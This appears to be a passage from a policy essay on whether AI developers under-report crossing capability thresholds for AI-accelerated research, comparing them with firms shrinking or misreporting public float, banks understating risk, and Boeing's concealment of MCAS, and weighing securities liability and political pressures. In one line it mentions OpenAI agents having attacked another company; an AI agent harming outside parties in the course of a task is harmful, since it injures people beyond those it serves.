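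The clustering below the line was modest. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected floats from annual reports for 1993 to 2015 and found no clustering before the act. Afterwards, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 he expected without clustering, an excess of about 13%. Almost all of the excess came before 2010. He estimates that the companies involved lowered their floats by no more than $1.2 million, and doubts that the rules were as burdensome as critics claimed. He accepts, though, that companies might strongly dislike a rule and still not avoid it if reducing their float was expensive.

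In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) found clustering at thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. Of the years they examined, it appeared only in those when the threshold had legal consequences, and they found none at arbitrary values with no rule attached. This is strong evidence that the rules caused the clustering. But they infer a heavier burden than Dharmapala does, with total compliance costs worth 4.1% of the median company's market value. Clustering alone can't settle the disagreement, because the estimated burden depends on what it costs a company to stay below the threshold.

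### Shrinking the float or misreporting it

A company can stay under $75 million by becoming smaller or by understating its size. Much of what economists have documented is companies actually becoming smaller.

Gao and colleagues found that, after the act, companies with floats from $45 million up to the line cut annual investment by 3.3% of their total assets compared with smaller ones. They were also more likely to pay cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. By contrast, Ewens and colleagues found no change in investment or insider ownership in their data. In their account, companies mainly replaced equity with debt, which lowers the float without shrinking the business.

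Companies also took advantage of the timing of the measurement. The SEC's rule calculated float from the share price on a single day, the last business day of the second fiscal quarter. Gao and colleagues found that bad news made up a larger share of company announcements in that quarter, by about 29 percentage points relative to the comparison group, though this rests on only 175 observations. Earnings were also less likely to rise in the second quarter, then rose more than usual in the third. The float on that day was accurate but unrepresentative, much as a capability test would be if a developer ran it just before giving the model better tools.

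A company calculating its float must leave out shares held by "affiliates", people or organisations that control it or share control with it, and deciding who counts as an affiliate requires judgement. Gao (2016), in *To Comply or Not to Comply*, found evidence of misreporting in these decisions. Companies facing higher compliance costs tended to class more shares as affiliated and report lower floats. According to Dharmapala, Gao used financial and ownership data on 716 companies to construct a benchmark float, then compared it with what they reported. Companies that were selling new shares, for which a larger float can bring favourable treatment, were less likely to under-report.

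In another study, Peter Iliev had already noticed apparent clustering among 301 companies and suggested that some had manipulated their 2004 floats to avoid the rules. To limit the distortion, Iliev used their 2002 floats, from before they had a reason to adjust them.

Outsiders can check a company's share price but can't easily check how many of its shares affiliates hold. Ideagen's *The float you can't check*, a post by a company that sells audit data, reports that in 2024 the median company excluded about 38% of its market value as held by affiliates, and that auditors have no duty to verify the count. A company near the line might get below it by reclassifying one large shareholder as an affiliate. In May 2026 the SEC proposed averaging the share price over ten trading days and changing a company's status only after it has been on the same side of a new $2 billion line for two years (Ropes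 & Gray, *SEC Proposes Major Overhaul of Public Company Reporting Framework*, 2026). That would make it harder to benefit from a brief fall in the share price, but the company would still decide who counts as an affiliate.

An AI developer has more room to misreport than these companies did, because estimating how much AI speeds up research involves judgement at almost every step, while calculating public float involves a market price and one contestable classification.

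### Boeing's account of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first model of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes the plane as the 12th derivative of the 737. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the previous version to be able to switch without flight simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

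New flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), threatened this plan. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. The more significant the FAA considered it, the stronger the case for simulator training would be. The FAA decided whether to require that training, but it depended on Boeing for information about how the software worked.

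Two 737 MAX crashes later killed 346 people. The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure prepared the main congressional account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a passage quoted in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the report found that Boeing had withheld "crucial information from the FAA, its customers, and 737 MAX pilots". It also found that the company had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

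Boeing later accepted a narrower version of the charge. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS. The group, which was responsible for pilot training, had left the software out of its final report and had not required simulator training. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

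Concealment was only part of the failure. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that congressional investigators also blamed Boeing's engineers and serious errors in government oversight. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), cites "faulty technical assumptions". Boeing could not have disclosed a danger its engineers had failed to recognise, but it could have told the FAA everything it knew about the software.

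The case shows that having a regulator, rather than the developer, decide whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold may not be enough. The FAA had the legal authority to require simulator training and far more experience with aircraft than any regulator has with automated AI research, but it still made its decision based on incomplete information. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's summary of its own experiments could make the same mistake.

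The Boeing case can't show how often companies behave this way. Investigators looked closely at the company because two of its aircraft had crashed, and nobody conducts a comparable inquiry into a certification that went well.

### Why the AI record is harder to check

The bank studies depend on outcomes that arrive quickly and often. Suppose trading losses follow a normal distribution, so that an accurate value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations. A bank that reports 20% less reports 1.86, and its losses will exceed that on about three days in 100 instead of one. Over a year of 250 trading days, an honest bank should have two or three exceptions and the under-reporting bank about eight. Real losses are less regular, but a moderate understatement still has a good chance of putting a bank in the Yellow zone within a year.

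If Larkfield reports a speed-up of 1.9 when the truth is 2.1, no later event exposes the error, because none reveals how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Researchers may therefore never be able to run the same test on AI developers, which weakens the comparison as proof of bias. The lack of a later check also removes a deterrent. Banks appear to have under-reported their risk even though regulators could count their exceptions, and an AI developer near its threshold has less reason to expect that anyone will show its estimate to be wrong.

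Forecasts could supply some of the missing outcomes. If Larkfield had to predict its next model's scores on a fixed set of tests, a regulator could compare the predictions with the results. The comparison would not settle how much of the progress was due to AI.

There are also very few developers to study. If five companies each reported four times a year, they would need about 25 years to produce as many observations as the bank study, which was itself small. The $75 million threshold stayed the same throughout the period covered by economists' studies of Section 404, while AI thresholds differ between companies and change from year to year.

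Early behaviour may not last. Companies that complied with Section 404 in its first years paid unusually high start-up costs, partly because few auditors knew the new rules, and the clustering below $75 million had almost vanished by the time the exemption became permanent. AI developers are still working out how burdensome their thresholds will be, so the first few determinations could show more avoidance than later ones. They could also show less if the most burdensome consequences have yet to apply to anyone.

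## Motives to report a high estimate, or to report early

The incentive argument assumes that no equally strong motive pushes a developer towards a high estimate. Banks may have had such a motive before the financial crisis, when they overstated their trading risk, perhaps to keep regulators away. AI developers may have several, since investors and recruits like fast progress, a prospectus that leaves out a danger can lead to lawsuits, and a company that campaigns for regulation needs evidence of the danger. But these pressures offset the motive to understate only if they affect the threshold determination itself.

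### Investors and recruits

Frontier models are so expensive to build that developers have to keep raising money. From his reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed about $800 billion to computing power and has $131 billion on hand, and he expects it to need to raise more. He adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to build better AI. An investor who believes this should welcome a report that the pace of research has doubled.

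Talk of danger does not seem to deter investors. Primack (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, that several sources still expected Anthropic to go public that year despite the alarm about AI safety. The Chinese technology site IT之家 notes that sceptics think a warning about self-improving AI in a prospectus may just be a sales pitch.

Investors are less likely to welcome a finding that stops the company from selling its models. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, is worth $50 billion, and declaring a doubling would raise its value by 1%, or $500 million. This gain would exceed the $300 million it would lose from a 90-day wait, but not the $2 billion it would lose from a year-long halt. Larkfield could also announce that AI is transforming its research while reporting a speed-up of only 1.9 to the regulator, which might gain it most of the $500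 million without a wait.

Recruits may respond to the same claims, because ambitious researchers want to work with the best models. Warnings don't obviously deter them. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. However, pay, culture and growth could explain that gap, and recruits can hear about fast progress from friends at the company without any formal determination.

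### Liability for a misleading prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (U.S. Code, *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) lets buyers sue if the statement contained a false material fact or left out one they needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. *Pleading Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933* explains that neither fraud nor mistake is an element of the claim, so buyers need not show that anyone meant to deceive them. The law firm Bracewell (2023) considers a Section 11 claim perhaps the easiest for investors to bring and the hardest to defend.

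California's SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Section 11 gives the company no such defence, but it protects directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) if they can show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. They therefore have a reason to question a convenient estimate before the company files it. Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, by contrast, two executives make the determination.

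Buyers can recover the difference between what they paid (up to the offering price) and what the shares are worth after the fall. Suppose Larkfield sells 100 million shares at $50 after telling investors that AI has sped up its research 1.6 times. A leaked memo then shows that its analysts had estimated 2.1 times. Larkfield has to begin its 90-day wait, customers lose trust in it, and the shares fall to $40. Buyers could claim $1 billion. If Larkfield proved that $6 of the $10 fall came from a slump in technology shares, they could still claim $400 million, which is 400 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

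With a $500 million fine alone, honest reporting was cheaper for Larkfield only if the chance of detection exceeded 52%. Adding a possible $1 billion claim lowers that figure to about 17%. The chance of detection is also likely to be higher, because investors whose lawsuit survives the early stages can demand internal documents.

A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. The Ninth Circuit's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023) concerned an annual report in which Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Shareholders said the company already knew this had happened, and the court let that part of their case go ahead. At the Supreme Court, the Justice Department supported the shareholders and called an incomplete risk warning "a quintessential half-truth". The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal without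 deciding the question, so the ruling still applies in California, where Anthropic is based.

Anthropic's amendments to its prospectus fit this rule closely. The company first warned that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time, and a week later admitted that it already had. In August, Anthropic had left its doubts about the factor of two out of the public version of its risk report, which was not part of a share offering. Three months later, when investors were about to gain the right to sue, it disclosed in the prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement.

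This timing doesn't prove that the law prompted the disclosure, because METR had published its own estimate of a doubling five days earlier. But the law and METR's estimate reinforce each other as pressures to disclose. If the prospectus had still described the crossing as a future possibility, METR's findings would have given investors' lawyers an obvious basis for challenging it.

### Limits of the securities motive

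Investors can recover money under Section 11 only if the shares lose value. If they would have welcomed news that research was speeding up, a low estimate may cost them nothing. Section 11 therefore deters understatement mainly where crossing the threshold would damage the business, for instance by forcing a halt, which is also where the motive to understate is strongest.

The law discourages high forecasts too. Companies normally have some legal protection when their predictions turn out to be wrong, but the U.S. Code excludes predictions made in connection with an initial public offering. The law professor Rose argues that this exclusion stops management from making nearly all public projections at that stage. Anthropic told investors that its determination rested on what it expected from future models, but it gave no figure or date, so little in the statement could be proved wrong.

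The pressure is also temporary. Buyers must sue within three years of the offering, and within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have discovered it. After a company lists its shares, investors who sue over its annual reports generally have to show that it misled them knowingly or recklessly. A company that never sells shares to the public avoids section 11.

Companies also protect themselves by warning investors about almost everything. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) calls them perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both can be right, because a company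 can list every danger without saying how likely it thinks each one is. Investors learn more from Anthropic's statement that it had met a defined threshold than from pages of general warnings.

### Developers that want regulation

Anthropic has campaigned for AI regulation, and evidence of acceleration helps its case. In June 2026, it published data on how much AI was speeding up its work and warned that institutions might not be ready. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that the company wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. Critics of such campaigns suspect a commercial motive, since large companies can afford to follow strict rules more easily than new rivals can. Whether its motive is commercial or sincere, the company has a reason to show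 that AI research is getting faster.

But Anthropic benefits from convincing lawmakers and competitors that AI development is accelerating, and its own threshold doesn't bind them. If Larkfield publishes a figure of 2.1 and Congress makes every developer wait 90 days, Larkfield falls only slightly behind, if at all, whereas if only its own policy applies, it waits while its rivals continue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. A company with that view has good reason to publicise acceleration but little reason to want a determination that delays only itself.

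The August risk report is a useful test of this motive. It came out between the June publication and Amodei's September call for a slowdown, when evidence of a possible doubling would have helped the campaign. Anthropic included such evidence in the private version, as Brinsa describes, but left it out of the public one. If the wish for regulation had been the stronger motive, the public version should have been more alarming than the private one.

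The campaign may have helped less directly, too. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories and named METR as a suitable one. METR was already examining Anthropic's data at the time. A company that asks for such scrutiny can't easily refuse it, and an evaluator with access to private evidence is more likely to notice a low estimate.

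### Staff and directors

Employees are most likely to know that a published estimate is lower than the internal one. They can resign, speak to journalists or report the company to a regulator, and laws such as SB 53 protect some of them when they do. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. The following month, current and former employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

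Companies can make it expensive for employees to speak out. In its exit agreements, OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped these terms in 2024 after journalists exposed them. Employees with shares may also lose money if a determination that a model has crossed a capability threshold delays its release.

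Staff can expose a lie much more easily than a favourable reading of mixed evidence. If Larkfield's analyst calculates a speed-up of 2.1 and the company publishes 1.6, she has a definite discrepancy to report. But if her range is 1.7 to 2.3 and the company publishes "below two", she has only a disagreement with her managers. The relevant researchers at Anthropic mostly leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold, so few would have had reason to protest against the August determination.

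Directors may have motives other than profit. Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty makes a determination that costs the company money easier to defend to shareholders, but it doesn't require the directors to make one.

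### Precautionary designations

Developers have sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without proof that it was. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its policy required for models able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could give such help. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but said it could no longer clearly do so. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

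Both companies could have cited the lack of proof and reported "below". The simple incentive argument predicts that they would, so these designations are evidence against it. They also show that a rule can make developers err towards caution if it puts the burden of proof on them, as Anthropic's policy did at the time.

Both designations cost money. Anthropic had to run classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. A research version from early 2025 added about 24% to the computing cost of running a model. But both companies had built most of the safeguards in advance. In February 2025, Anthropic tested its classifiers in public and said that its next model might well need the stronger protections. OpenAI had been using an automated monitor for biological threats on its o3 model since April. By the time of the designations, the companies had spent much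 of the money, and neither had to delay a finished product for long to build new protections.

Anthropic had also made its own security requirements easier to meet. Eight days before it released Opus 4, it dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. The designation might therefore have required more work under the earlier wording.

A threshold is supposed to make developers prepare before they reach it, and here it apparently did, so having safeguards ready is no reason to dismiss the designations. But a company without safeguards would have had a much stronger reason to find its model below the threshold, and the two cases can't show what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done in that position.

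In the same summer, OpenAI had more to lose from a High rating on models whose weights anyone could download. It postponed their release in July for more safety tests. A High rating could have blocked the release, because OpenAI could not filter or withdraw a model running on other people's computers. The company trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, concluded that even this version fell short of High, and released the models in August. Given the incentive to under-report, we would expect a finding below High, but a company looking for an easy way to rule out High would hardly have chosen such a demanding test.

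The best example of a precautionary finding that came with a real delay is from 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and paused a large training run. The pause was short, and OpenAI was under public pressure after its agents had attacked another company. No precautionary designation for automated AI research appears to have forced a developer to delay anything.

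### Different claims for different audiences

A company can boast to its customers while being modest in its compliance documents, so public boasts don't prove that its determinations are unbiased. Anthropic's statements in 2026 fit this pattern to some extent. It advertised an eightfold rise in code in June and reported a less than twofold speed-up in August. Both can be true because they measure different things. A developer can therefore choose an impressive measure for customers and a modest one for regulators without contradicting itself.

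Secrecy makes it easier to report a high estimate. Customers and the public can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so they can't check such an estimate, whether the company made it to boast or out of caution.

A share offering makes it harder to tell each audience something different. Investors read the warnings and the sales pitch in the same document, and section 12 of the Securities Act extends liability to misleading statements a seller makes to buyers in person. A regulator could apply similar pressure by asking a developer for every estimate of the same quantity it has given its board or investors.

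### The political cost of candour

Speaking openly about danger can also harm a developer. In October 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had warned investors that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that the possible consequences the company listed included investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. President Trump had attacked Amodei on social media the month before.

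Anthropic had reason to take the risk seriously. Nolan writes that in February Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August and called the government's actions retaliatory, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

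That dispute was about limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen to a company that reported a high capability estimate. No official appears to have punished Anthropic for declaring that it had met its threshold. But such a declaration could still cause political trouble. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the risks in the filing, and a government would have more reason to take control of a company whose AI was about to build its own successors.

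Anthropic declared the threshold crossing despite the prospect of retaliation, two weeks after warning of it in its IPO filing. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios as saying that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. Another developer might be less willing to take the risk, especially if it depended on government customers.

Even a modest political risk could matter when the formal consequence of crossing the threshold is light. If Larkfield only has to notify a regulator, an honest report costs it $60 million, which is cheaper than the $90 million expected cost of a low report. Suppose a high estimate also brings a 20% chance of losing government contracts worth $400 million in profit. The expected cost of crossing then rises by $80 million to $140 million, and Larkfield would save $50 million by reporting "below".
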